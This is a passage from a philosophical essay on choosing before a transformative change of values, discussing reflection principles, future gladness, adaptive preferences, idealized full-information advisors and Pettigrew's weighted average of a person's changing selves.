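Supposing she will be 80% confident of rain tomorrow morning, she should be 80% confident of it now. If she doesn't know how confident she will be, her present confidence should equal the average of her possible future levels, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose there is a 60% chance that new evidence will leave her 90% confident and a 40% chance that it will leave her 20% confident. She should now be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% confident.

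Van Fraassen illustrates the principle with a weather forecaster who announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50%. The forecaster's procedures guarantee that his morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. Something must be wrong with the evening forecast, since he can already tell that he will lower it.

The obvious counterexample is Ulysses, who believes that steering for the rocks would be a disaster but expects the Sirens' song to convince him that it would bring peace and happiness. He should not adopt that later belief now. Van Fraassen replies that if the song will destroy Ulysses's ability to form considered opinions, whatever he shouts from the mast will not express his opinion, any more than words dictated by a torturer or planted by a hypnotist would. If he will keep that ability, van Fraassen argues, he should commit himself to changing his mind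 only in ways he regards as rational, and then he need not expect to end up believing the Sirens.

Van Fraassen illustrates the second part with a joke he found as graffiti in a Princeton washroom, which said that a dietary deficiency causes philosophical materialism. A scientist who has proved this, and is not a materialist, might learn that her diet will have the deficiency for the next five years. She should resolve to watch for the pull towards materialism and give in to it only if she finds good arguments, rather than become a materialist in anticipation. Richard Jeffrey preferred to amend the principle so that it covers only changes the person considers reasonable. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) likewise describes the original principle as one about learning and other favourable changes in belief.

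On either approach, people must separate good changes of mind from bad ones before they defer to their future selves, and they must do so from their current perspective. With beliefs, they can use outside evidence. For example, drinkers often feel sure they can drive safely, but accident figures show they are wrong.

### What a reflection principle for values would need

Van Fraassen applies the same reasoning to values. A boy called Pierino thinks one block is worth three marbles, and he knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. Today he is willing to trade three marbles for one block, and next year he will be willing to trade nine blocks to get the three marbles back. He ends with the marbles he started with and eight fewer blocks, though he knew from the start that both trades would seem fair to him. He can avoid accepting such losses only if his present valuation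 lies within the range of valuations he thinks he might have later.

Van Fraassen no longer rests his case on arguments of this kind, which he thinks depend on too simple a model of decision. For Ana's purposes, they are also weak because they favour values that agree over time without showing whether the earlier self should adopt the later self's values or the later self should have kept the earlier self's. Pierino loses his blocks because his values change predictably, and he would be just as safe if he could keep his present values for good.

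There is a better reason to defer to the later self about beliefs than about values. Beliefs aim at the truth, the truth about tomorrow's rain does not change when someone's opinion does, and the later self normally has all the earlier self's evidence and more. A similar principle for values would need a target that stays the same while the person changes. It would also need a later self who still knows and can appreciate what the earlier one did, and who has not been impaired or manipulated.

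A fixed target exists if a person has a constant aim, as Fred does when he wants the diamond throughout, or if some lives are better than others whatever anyone thinks of them. Ana's later self may then be better placed to judge whether her change was good, but her approval is only evidence that it was and does not make it so. If value instead depends on a person's own attitudes, the target changes when the attitudes do. Ana's earlier and later selves can then both be right about what is valuable by their own lights, and there is no shared question on which one could be the expert.

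Manipulation is also harder to detect in values than in beliefs. If a pill changed people's values but left their memory and reasoning intact, they would pass any test of competence, and no outside evidence, such as accident figures, would show that they were mistaken. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he already knows that the rocks will sink his ship, but someone about to take the pill can object only by appealing to the values it would remove or to how it works.

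### Harman on future gladness

People often make decisions by asking what they will be glad to have done. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She concludes that she should work because she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and this reasoning looks sound.

Now imagine parents whose baby, Stevie, is deaf. A cochlear implant would let him understand speech and learn to speak. The parents know several deaf adults whose friendships, interests and characters owe a great deal to their deafness. These friends don't wish that a doctor had cured them as babies, because they would have become quite different people, and their own parents feel the same. Stevie's parents therefore expect that if they refuse the implant, they will come to love the deaf man he becomes and will be glad of their choice. Harman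 sets out the principle on which their reasoning seems to rely, and with it the argument runs as follows:

1. If we don't cure Stevie's deafness, we will later prefer to have made that choice, and our preference will be reasonable and free of misleading evidence.
2. If people reasonably expect that they will reasonably prefer something later, and that they will be no worse placed to know or evaluate things then, they should prefer it now.
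3. So we should now prefer not to cure his deafness.
4. So we should not cure it.

Harman calls the second premise Reflection for Desires, after van Fraassen's principle. She accepts the first premise, which already excludes easy cases, such as a drug that makes someone unreasonably delighted with terrible decisions. The parents' gladness is different because they will fully understand their situation. One also can't dismiss it by saying that people should always prefer the better outcome. Parents can admit that things would have gone better if a doctor had cured their child and still reasonably not wish for the very different person who would have resulted.

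The argument fails at the second premise. Between the decision and their later gladness, the parents come to love a grown man whose character has developed through his deafness, and that makes it reasonable for them to prefer that he be as he is. When they decide, that man does not yet exist for them to love. They learn nothing in the meantime that bears on whether the implant would be good for a baby. So a preference can be reasonable later without having been reasonable earlier, and it can be reasonable even if the other choice would have been better in every way that the parents should care about.

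Harman assumes that it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people deny. But her criticism of the second premise depends only on the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving Stevie deaf. She also has an example that doesn't involve deafness. A fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a child now. The girl knows that she would love the child and be glad to have had it, but she should still wait, because if she waited she would be a better-prepared mother and her own life would go much better.

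If the girl waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Like Ana, she will approve of whatever she does. Harman denies that this makes both options reasonable, because having a child at fourteen is not reasonable. Comparing how glad she would be doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is just managing to balance her work, money and family, and who knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be only mildly pleased with her prudence. She would therefore be gladder after making the worse choice. So Ana can't settle her own case by noting that her later self's 9 is higher than her earlier self's 6.

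Future gladness still has value as evidence. Harman will be glad to have worked on her paper because working was the better choice, so her gladness is a sign of what she should do. In general, she treats future gladness as a good but defeasible reason for thinking that a choice is right. That reason loses its force if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for someone or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

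The inability to identify with that other person matters most for Ana. Harman discusses someone who thinks of joining the army reserves in peacetime and expects to become tougher, more self-assured and more respectful of authority, traits this person would value only after acquiring them. No new child or loved one is involved, and the argument for joining may look quite good, but Harman thinks it fails like the others. If the person would approve of the soldier's character only because they had acquired it, that future approval is no reason to become a soldier.

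This seems right, but it may discount too much. A man who has lost his racial prejudice may also be unable to identify with the person he would have been, yet his gladness still counts for something. He can give reasons for it that don't depend on his attachment to his present self, such as the false things he used to believe. Parents can also tell people who are considering having children things that don't depend on such attachment. *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* takes up the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because it reflects their gladness that their children exist. A prospective parent would learn more by asking them what happened to their sleep, friendships and work, and which parts of the day they look forward to, than by asking whether they are glad.

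### Methods that approve of themselves

Theories of idealization don't obviously avoid these problems by deferring only to a later self who has reflected well, because someone has to say what counts as reflecting well. Ana's idealized self can't choose the method because, as with the ancient Greeks, some method must first produce that self.

Suppose Ana could spend a year in one of three ways. If she went on a silent retreat, she would come to prize calm, think that only calm people judge well, and recommend retreats. If she debated her fiercest opponents, she would come to care most about justice, distrust any conviction that had not survived an attack, and recommend debate. If she lived with a skilled cult leader, she would come home devoted to him and certain that he had opened her eyes. Each later Ana would approve of the method that produced her and think the other two had gone astray.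 All three methods therefore satisfy the instruction to use whichever method her idealized self would choose.

A defender of idealization can hope that the respectable methods converge, so that Ana would reach much the same values through either retreat or debate if she continued long enough. Her choice between them would then not matter. But the cult would lead her to different values, and its graduates are enthusiastic about it, so the defender needs a reason for excluding it that doesn't depend on their judgment.

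Self-approval still has some use in ruling out bad courses of reflection. If most people who go through one look back on it with horror, that counts heavily against it. But approval is only a minimum standard, since some forms of indoctrination also meet it.

### Adaptive preferences

Approval can also come from giving up. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms by adjusting to the available options, which are often restricted. Elster doubted that people's contentment could justify restricting their options if they had stopped wanting what they couldn't have. He distinguished this kind of adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what is possible, as a Stoic might, because the fox neither chooses nor notices his change of taste.

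The worry applies to any later self who cannot change back. A vampire cannot become human again and so has every motive to find human life dull. But the worry is too broad if it condemns all adjustment. Most people who once hoped to be professional footballers no longer grieve over it at forty, and they are not deceiving themselves. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argued that such preferences can give people good reasons to act, provided that they would endorse them on reflection. That test is sensible for the would-be footballer, but less reassuring for someone whose upbringing has shaped how they reflect as well as what they want, since their endorsement may have the same source as the preference.

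Elizabeth Barnes raised a different objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). An observer who calls a deaf woman's preference for her own life sour grapes must already believe that her life is the worse option. Her testimony was supposed to help decide whether it is, but the label gives the observer a reason to ignore that testimony, along with the high ratings that many disabled people give their lives. Harman agrees that the woman's preference need not be misguided. She denies only that it shows that being deaf is as good as hearing, because it would be reasonable for the woman to prefer the life that had formed her whether or not it was as good.

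In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017), Rosa Terlazzo connects this debate directly with transformative experience. She argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. Suppose a girl grows up in a village with no school for girls and learns to weave. By thirty, weaving is the centre of her life and she has no wish to study. Giving it up for school would now be worse for her, but as a girl she would have been better off going to school and becoming someone who loved learning. She is right to keep weaving, though her contentment doesn't justify the village's failure to provide a school for girls.

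On Terlazzo's view, Ana's later approval can be a good reason for her to live by her new values, but it doesn't by itself show that she did well to change. That depends on the alternatives she had at the time, including other changes that would have given her different and perhaps better values.

### Better off "as judged by themselves"

Some policymakers already use people's own approval as a standard. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the nudge, proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A nudge is a measure, such as a reminder or a default option, that steers people towards a choice without removing the others. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, asks whether this means their judgement before the nudge or after it.

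Often the earlier and later selves agree. A heart patient who wants to take his pills but forgets them welcomes his doctor's text messages, and a smoker who has been trying to stop welcomes the frightening pictures on the packet. In both cases the nudge helps people do what they already wanted. But Sunstein also imagines a woman whose default health plan is cheap and covers relatively little, and who prefers that plan. If the default were instead an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would prefer that one. She had no preference beforehand, and she will be satisfied with whichever plan she gets.

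Sunstein concludes that the test still limits what planners may do, although it does not always pick out one option. If an employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria and a woman who used to enjoy heavier meals now enjoys salad, the change passes, but it would fail if she disliked the salad. He admits that this may not be much comfort if planners succeed by altering what people want, citing the end of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother. He suggests choosing among the options that pass by looking directly at people's welfare or finding out what informed people pick when they must choose actively.

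In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) extend the problem to transformative experiences. People may be happy with such a choice whichever way they make it, in which case the test has no unique answer. The stakes are higher than with health plans, because the option a person takes also shapes the person who will judge it. Paul and Sunstein think that measures of welfare might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts that the goods of very different lives can be compared. Pettigrew would repair the test by combining the judgements of a person's different selves.

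Sunstein's other suggestion would be hard to use here, because the people who know what parenthood is like are the ones whose values it may have changed. Measuring welfare is difficult for a related reason. If researchers ask people how satisfied they are, they will get the later self's rating again. They could instead look at health, friendship or freedom from pain, which might well show that one life is better for Ana than the other, but neither of her selves has to accept that standard.

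## Whether one idealized self could have all the relevant experience

If neither of Ana's two selves is well placed to judge both of her possible lives, a natural solution is to imagine a third Ana who has lived both from beginning to end, remembers both and reasons without mistakes. Ana might accept this judge's verdict more readily than a researcher's measure of her welfare, because the judge would still be Ana.

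### Railton's informed advisor

Philosophers have developed this idea in full-information accounts of a person's good, which hold that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew all about their options. These accounts revise the simpler theory that whatever people want is good for them, which fails when people don't know what they are choosing or missing. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tasted it. He traces the full-information idea back to Mill's competent judges. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. David Enoch has questioned why anyone who thinks desires create value should idealize them, and Sobel answers that informed desires respond to what an option would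 really be like.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains how the requirements on the informed self grow. It needs greater intellectual powers, because facts are useless to people who can't understand them. Someone choosing between two films also needs to know how each would affect them, which they can find out only by watching both. If the choice is between lives, the informed self must have lived every life open to the person. It must also be instrumentally rational, or good at choosing means to its ends.

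An informed self may want things that would be no use to the actual person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and longs to prove difficult theorems. The actual person also needs some things the informed self doesn't. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, gives the example of someone going to the cinema who should look up when the film starts, but whose informed self already knows and so has no wish to.

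Peter Railton's solution, published in 1986, was to treat the informed self as an advisor. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage. Railton takes an actual person, A, and imagines A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's own psychology, circumstances and history. He calls the result A+. A's good then depends on what A+ would want for A:

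X is good for A if and only if A+, considering A's actual situation, would want A to want X.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels ill and wants milk. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he wants the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. This is like the case of Fred and the boxes, because Lonnie wants to feel better throughout and lacks only a fact about how to do it. Ana's advisor has a harder job because it must compare lives in which she would have different aims, which requires knowing what each life is like.

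### Three ways of getting to know a life

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considered how an advisor could acquire this knowledge and concluded that no method works.

The advisor might read a complete and accurate report of each life. Sobel objects that some experiences are revelatory. In a passage Villiger quotes, he writes that people can be vividly aware of the facts and still be "dead to the import" they later find in them. Someone may know every symptom of grief and still be surprised by how much it matters. Villiger counts Sobel as a forerunner of Paul, and the torture example that Dougherty and colleagues used against Paul counts against him too. Reports are good enough for many comparisons, but they help less when the people writing them have different values. If a monk reports deep peace and a politician reports a thrilling fight, the reports do not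 give the advisor a standard for comparing the two.

The advisor could instead live the lives one after another, but the first life would affect how the advisor experiences the second. Suppose Tomas, who is twenty, can take over his parents' farm or join a touring band. His advisor lives both lives to old age and rates each from 0 to 10.

| Order | Farm | Band | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm first, then band | 8 | 5 | Farm |
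| Band first, then farm | 4 | 7 | Band |

The advisor prefers whichever life he lives first, although the farm and the band are the same in both rows. If he spends a lifetime on the farm before joining the band, he misses the neighbours and the seasons, and one concert hall seems much like another. If he starts with a lifetime on the road, he later finds the farm quiet and small.

Averaging over the two orders, which gives each life a 6, is misleading because Tomas will live only one of these lives and will come to it without memories of the other. The 4 and the 5 therefore describe lives that aren't open to him. The remaining ratings, 8 for the farm and 7 for the band, come from a man who has only farmed and a man who has only toured, and the two men may not use the scale in the same way.

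Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, illustrates the distortion with the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If every life on the list included 1963, the news would shock the advisor only the first time. Reliving a life to check its rating would not help, because repetition can leave an advisor bored, bitter or indifferent, as Don Loeb has objected.

People who test ice cream have a milder version of this problem. Sobel's 2009 article describes how they can cleanse the palate between flavours and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. The equivalent for lives is to remove the memory of each life before the next begins, then restore all the memories at the end. Sobel thought this amnesia model was the most plausible of the three. Under this model, Tomas's advisor would experience farming as a farmer does and touring as a musician does.

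The difficulty comes when the advisor's memories return, because recalling a life from a new standpoint can be very different from living it. He remembers being content on the farm, but he was content partly because he didn't feel he was missing anything, and he now remembers sixty years of what the farm lacked. He could ignore how the farm strikes him now and rely on the rating of 8 he gave it at the time. But then he is using reports from two earlier selves whose standards may differ, which is the problem that living the lives was supposed to solve.

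Sobel also worried that the process might drive the advisor mad, or that an advisor used to near-perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. The second judgement would resemble that of someone who imagines their own life after a severe brain injury and sees only the loss. Both worries are speculative, since nobody has observed the psychology of such an advisor. A theorist can require the advisor to be sane, but crazy88 and their co-author point out that an advisor able to stay sane through the process might be too different from the actual person to speak for them.

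Campbell defends a version of the amnesia model that gives the judge an easier task. The judge ranks lives only by how satisfying they feel from the inside, comparing two at a time and reliving them as often as necessary. A life scores two points for each win and one for each tie. Campbell argues that all competent judges would agree, because how much someone enjoyed an experience is a fact about that experience. He may be right about enjoyment, but he accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that the person's informed self might not want that life for them. Tomas, too, may care more about keeping the farm in the family than about how he would feel.

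### Rosati on character and authority

Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that the problem is more fundamental than memory, because fully appreciating a life requires a certain character, and some lives require incompatible ones. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, contrasts choosing a life with choosing ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach doesn't change a person's tastes, but someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness is choosing whether to develop or stifle their own sensitivity. A sympathetic advisor would wince at every snub in the obtuse life, while an obtuse advisor would miss most of what makes the sympathetic life worth living. An advisor who could take on either character at will might have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

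Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine. Campbell adds that nobody has to appreciate both lives at once, just as people can compare chocolate and strawberry without tasting them together. He also expects that living many other people's lives would make an obtuse judge less obtuse. It may well, but then the judge has become sympathetic before the comparison starts. If that makes it a better judge, it is because sympathy is a better trait to judge with, which the theory was not supposed to assume.

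Campbell reports that J. David Velleman criticized Brandt for a similar gap. No human being can know everything, so a theorist who imagines a fully informed person must imagine changes to that person's mind. Many different changes would work, and they could produce informed selves with different desires. Tomas's advisor might lean towards farming or music, depending on how the theorist altered Tomas's mind to hold all that information.

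In her other argument, Rosati grants that a fully informed advisor could exist and asks why the actual person should listen to it. In a passage quoted in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Railton himself held that a person's good must be something they would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. Rosati wants the actual person, as they are now, to feel some pull when they learn what the advisor wants for them.

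In Norlin's example, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her idealized self, acting as her advisor, must be able to feel her friends' discomfort to know how this affects them, and may therefore want her to be gentler. If the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would want it. The woman could also object that the advisor isn't really her. Rosati is unsure how much weight this objection deserves. As Shemmer explains, Rosati allows that the advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, provided that its standpoint addresses the concerns that made the person seek advice.

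The comparison with chocolate seems too strong for many real cases. The blunt woman probably wants to keep her friends, and the advisor can warn her that she is losing them. She may also wish she were kinder. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati that such personal ideals are already part of what motivates a person. They give the woman a reason to listen even if she can't yet feel what the advisor feels.

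But some advice has no such connection to what the person already cares about. Zhuang imagines David, who feels nothing for music but whose informed self has become a fan and wants him to go to a nearby festival. The informed David's love of music does not by itself show that the actual David would get anything out of going. If he would come to love it after an hour, the advice is good, but if he would first need years of training that would change what he cares about, he is in Ana's position. His informed self's enthusiasm is then as hard for him to use as her later self's rating of 9 is for her.

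### Galaxy Joe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this distance between person and advisor by taking "full information" literally. No human brain could hold that much information, so he imagines a version of himself with a perfectly efficient brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe.

Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe his ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines that are computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe cannot explain its appeal. He suggests it is a little like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and says the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. The original Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he can see what is good about that. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a grave mistake.

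The original Joe knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same process. But the change makes whoever undergoes it approve of it, so he can't tell from this agreement whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has ended up with values alien to his own.

We have some reason to defer. A four-year-old can't understand why an adult would spend years on a mathematical proof, but the adult isn't wrong to value it. If we accepted only the improvements we understood in advance, we would rule out much of what education does for people. Yet adults can recognize most of what matters to the child, such as being warm, having friends and not being frightened. Galaxy Joe would be easier to trust if he too still cared about the puppies and could say what outweighed them.

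He could also pass tests that the original Joe can check, such as curing diseases or predicting earthquakes. That would be excellent evidence that he knows more, but much weaker evidence that his values are an improvement, because a mind with almost any aims could use the same knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes this point about informed preferences in general, citing Hume's view that full information and instrumental rationality are compatible with any ends, including harmful ones.

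Asking whether galaxy Joe is still Joe does not help much either. Carlsmith notes that someone who grounds value in idealized attitudes could require only a suitable psychological continuity between the two, rather than strict identity. But continuity could hold at every stage of a long series of changes and still lead to someone who shares none of the original's values. Whether the original's approval of each small step would make the result trustworthy is a separate question.

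### Less information, closer advisors and more of them

One response is to require the advisor to have less information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments count only against accounts that require the advisor to know everything. A theorist could instead require people to know everything they are capable of knowing. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and has the available information. Mark Murphy, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of Sobel's article, also suggests that a theory that requires less information might escape the objections.

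This version keeps the most convincing part of the original idea. Lonnie still learns about clear liquids, and Tomas can spend a summer on the farm and a month with the band before he decides. But there is no longer a single judge who knows both lives from experience. Ana's earlier and later selves are capable of knowing different things, so they may still disagree even if each is as well informed as she can be.

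Another possibility is to keep the advisor well informed but tie its advice to the actual person's concerns. Shemmer shows why some tie is necessary. If an informed self wants leisure for itself but hard work for the actual person, this preference may come only from a perverse wish to see that person suffer. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards people means wanting what is good for them, and the theory was meant to define what is good for them.

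Shemmer instead requires that the advisor be able to justify the advice to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust. Suppose an informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, and now wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person can reasonably refuse, so on Shemmer's view the informed self should not want this for them. The same rule would rule out galaxy Joe's advice unless he could justify it to someone the original Joe trusts, perhaps a somewhat cleverer human.

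The rule protects people from being overruled by an idealized self who is effectively a stranger to them. But Shemmer acknowledges that it also makes the notion of a person's good narrower than the ordinary one. A man who finds nothing to enjoy in music may have a better life if he learns to enjoy it, but it may be impossible to justify this to him, or to anyone he trusts, without relying on a love of music that the facts alone don't require.

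A third response uses many advisors instead of one. Crazy88 and their co-author propose a parliament, adapting an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting from different ages and developing along different paths, and some of them would vote and trade with one another over what to recommend. No member has to live several lives, so the problems with amnesia do not arise. The parliament also addresses Sobel's "too many voices" objection, that people's outlooks change over their lives and each outlook would yield its own informed self. Campbell asks, for example, whether the advisor of a fifty-year-old called Susan should be an idealized version of her at five, twenty or fifty.

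The parliament has its own problems. Tomas's would include a farmer who has never toured and a musician who has never farmed, and each might misjudge the other's life. The choice of members could also decide the result. If most of the paths open to someone would drive them mad, a random selection would produce a mad majority. Someone would still have to decide how many seats to give the farmers, even if a comment on the essay is right that the number of voices is limited only by how many the available hardware can model.

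Crazy88 and their co-author reply that the parliament is meant as a practical way to find out roughly what someone values, and does not have to define it. An approximate method can tolerate some errors that would ruin a definition. A commenter in *Against utilitarianism* suggests that when informed selves recommend different lives, the lives may be incomparable. A theory of well-being need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head. Tomas might then make no mistake whichever life he chose, but his advisors could still help him. If the farmer and the musician both look back with horror on a third life, in which he drinks away his twenties, he has good reason to avoid it.

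## Weighing earlier and later selves together

A parliament of Tomas's possible selves can't decide anything until each self has been given a number of votes. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, offers a more exact way to divide authority among a person's standpoints, without idealized advisors. He argues that people should choose by a weighted average of their past values, their current values and the values they would come to have. He had faced the problem himself, having spent years unable to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he had watched friends' values change when they became parents.

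### Choosing on behalf of a group

In *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post about the book, Pettigrew thinks he should treat himself as "a corporate entity, a collective" made up of selves with different values. The self who faces a decision makes it for all the others, much as an official chooses for citizens who want different things.

The selves in such a group may disagree about the facts as well as about what they want. Pettigrew lets the present self use its own probabilities, as long as they take account of what it knows about its opinions at other times. The other selves cannot complain about this, because they all want the truth and the present self is doing its best to find it. They could complain if the present self considered only its own values, so Pettigrew combines the values of all the selves.

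To score an option a, he considers each way s that the world and the person's life might go:

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

P(s | a) is the probability the present self gives to the course of events s if the person chooses a. U₁(s) is how highly the person's first self in s rates the whole of s, U₂(s) is the second self's rating, and so on. The weights α lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. This is the ordinary formula for expected value, except that it uses a weighted average of the selves' ratings instead of a single self's rating.

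Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now rates the police job 3 and the conservation job 5, because the police would give her little room for self-direction. If she joined the police, she would come to care more about conformity and would rate that job 10. If she chose conservation, her values would not change. If we ignore her past selves and give her future self a weight of w and her present self a weight of 1 − w, the conservation job scores 5 and the police job scores 3(1 − w) + 10w = 3 + 7w. She should therefore join the police if w is greater than 2/7.

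Pettigrew uses averages because he thinks a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. Ana's earlier self rates her changed life 2 and her later self rates it 9, so a joint rating of 10 would be further from both than a joint rating of 9 would be. He argues that, given a suitable measure of distance, any set of joint ratings other than a weighted average has this fault. But every number from 2 to 9 is a weighted average of Ana's two ratings, so the argument does not determine which weights she should use.

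### Which selves count

Ana's earlier self rates staying 6 and changing 2, while her later self rates them 1 and 9. If both selves' ratings count for both lives, and the later self has weight w, Stay scores 6(1 − w) + 1w = 6 − 5w and Change scores 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w. However, if Ana stays, the self who would rate that life 1 will never exist. Pettigrew's formula includes only the selves who exist in the life being scored. The Ana who stays will go on rating her life 6, so Stay scores 6 whatever the weights are.

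| Whose ratings count | Stay | Change | Change wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selves, in either life | 6 − 5w | 2 + 7w | w > 1/3 |
| Only selves who would exist | 6 | 2 + 7w | w > 4/7 |

With equal weights, the two methods lead to opposite choices. Suppose Ana's life has two periods, before and after the time of reflection, and she adds one rating from each. If both selves count whichever life she chooses, Stay totals 6 + 1 = 7 and Change totals 2 + 9 = 11. If only the selves who would exist in the chosen life count, Stay totals 6 + 6 = 12 and Change still totals 11.

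Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, supports leaving out merely possible selves. He considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. This person is Ana's opposite, since they will wish they had chosen differently whatever they do. Bykvist concludes, among other things, that what people should do for their own good doesn't depend on how they would have felt about a life if they had never led it.

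Whether he is right about Ana depends on why her later self's opinion matters. If it matters because her later self's wishes can be satisfied or frustrated, the 1 she gives Stay is irrelevant, because that self won't exist if Ana stays. But if it matters because reflection has made her a better judge, the 1 is relevant even if that self never exists. Similarly, Fred's informed preference for box B matters even if nobody ever tells him where the diamond is. Pettigrew's comparison with a group of citizens fits the first view, while theories of idealization rely on the second.

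Even after we leave out merely possible selves, we still have to settle how many selves there are. If Ana would live for two periods after reflecting, weighting equal periods equally gives Stay 18 and Change 2 + 9 + 9 = 20, so she should change. If one past period with her present values also counts, Stay scores higher, 24 to 22. Counting past periods this way gives people more reason to keep their values the longer they have held them.

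Some choices also affect how long a person lives. Suppose someone must choose between a life of four decades, each of which they would rate 6, and a life of one decade, which they would rate 7. Averaging the ratings favours the short life, but adding them up by decade favours the long one, by 24 to 7. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) acknowledges that making the weights add up to 1 may be implausible when lives contain different numbers of selves, for the same reason that average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average well-being, is implausible.

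### Finding a common scale

All these sums depend on a 9 from Ana's later self meaning the same as a 9 from her earlier self. Suppose the later self's ratings are twice as high as they should be, so the correct ones are 0.5 and 4.5. If both selves count equally in either life, Stay and Change now tie at 6.5. The effect is greater under Pettigrew's method, where Change scores 2 + 2.5w. That never reaches Stay's 6, so Ana should stay even if her later self has all the weight.

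We can't tell whether to halve the numbers by asking each self about its own preferences. Pettigrew measures how strongly people want something by the risks they would take to get it. If the worst outcome has a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, an outcome is worth 0.7 to someone who is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the method gives each self a scale but doesn't show how to convert one self's scale into another's. Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising this problem for a single person's selves, in 2015.

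Economists and philosophers face the same problem when they compare the wishes of different people, and Pettigrew finds that their usual solutions fail here. One solution scores each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. But then a man who imagined ever worse tortures would raise the score of his lemon ice cream, because it would move further from the bottom of his scale. The rule would also prejudge Ana's choice. If her two lives were the only outcomes, each self would give 1 to the life it preferred and 0 to the other. Stay would then score 1 and Change would score w, so Change could at best tie with Stay.

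The economist John Harsanyi proposed that people compare lives by imagining themselves in one another's place, for instance by asking whether it would be better to be Ben with one job or Camille with another. To use this method, Ana would have to imagine being her later self, which Paul says people cannot do before a transformative experience.

A third solution looks for things that both selves value equally. Aneri's earlier and later selves may agree on how much difference chocolate ice cream makes to the value of an outcome. But they disagree about the outcomes themselves, because a complete description of an outcome includes her career, and she now values every life in the police more than she used to. That shared difference fixes the size of a unit on the two scales but not their zero points. Pettigrew needs both, because different options can produce different selves. If Ana's later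 self added 2 to all her ratings, Change would rise from 5.5 to 6.5 at equal weights and overtake Stay, which would remain at 6.

Pettigrew's own proposal is the matching intervals solution, in which people compare how much their opinion of one outcome has changed with how far apart they used to rate two outcomes. Suppose Ana's earlier self also rated three other lives, at 10, 8 and 3. Her later self might judge that Change has risen in her estimation by as much as the earlier gap between the first and third of these lives, and that Stay has fallen by as much as the earlier gap between the second and third. Change has then risen by 7, from 2 to 9, and Stay has fallen by 5, from 6 to 1. Two such matches are enough to fix both the unit and the zero.

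People do make comparisons of this kind, as when a mother says she cares more about her son than she ever did about her career. But the later self has to remember how strongly she used to feel, and her new values may distort her memory. Someone who has lost a strong faith may remember it as lukewarm. Ana also has to choose before her later self can make the comparison. She could ask people who have been through a similar change, but she would be relying on their memories and assuming that her own feelings would shift by about as much.

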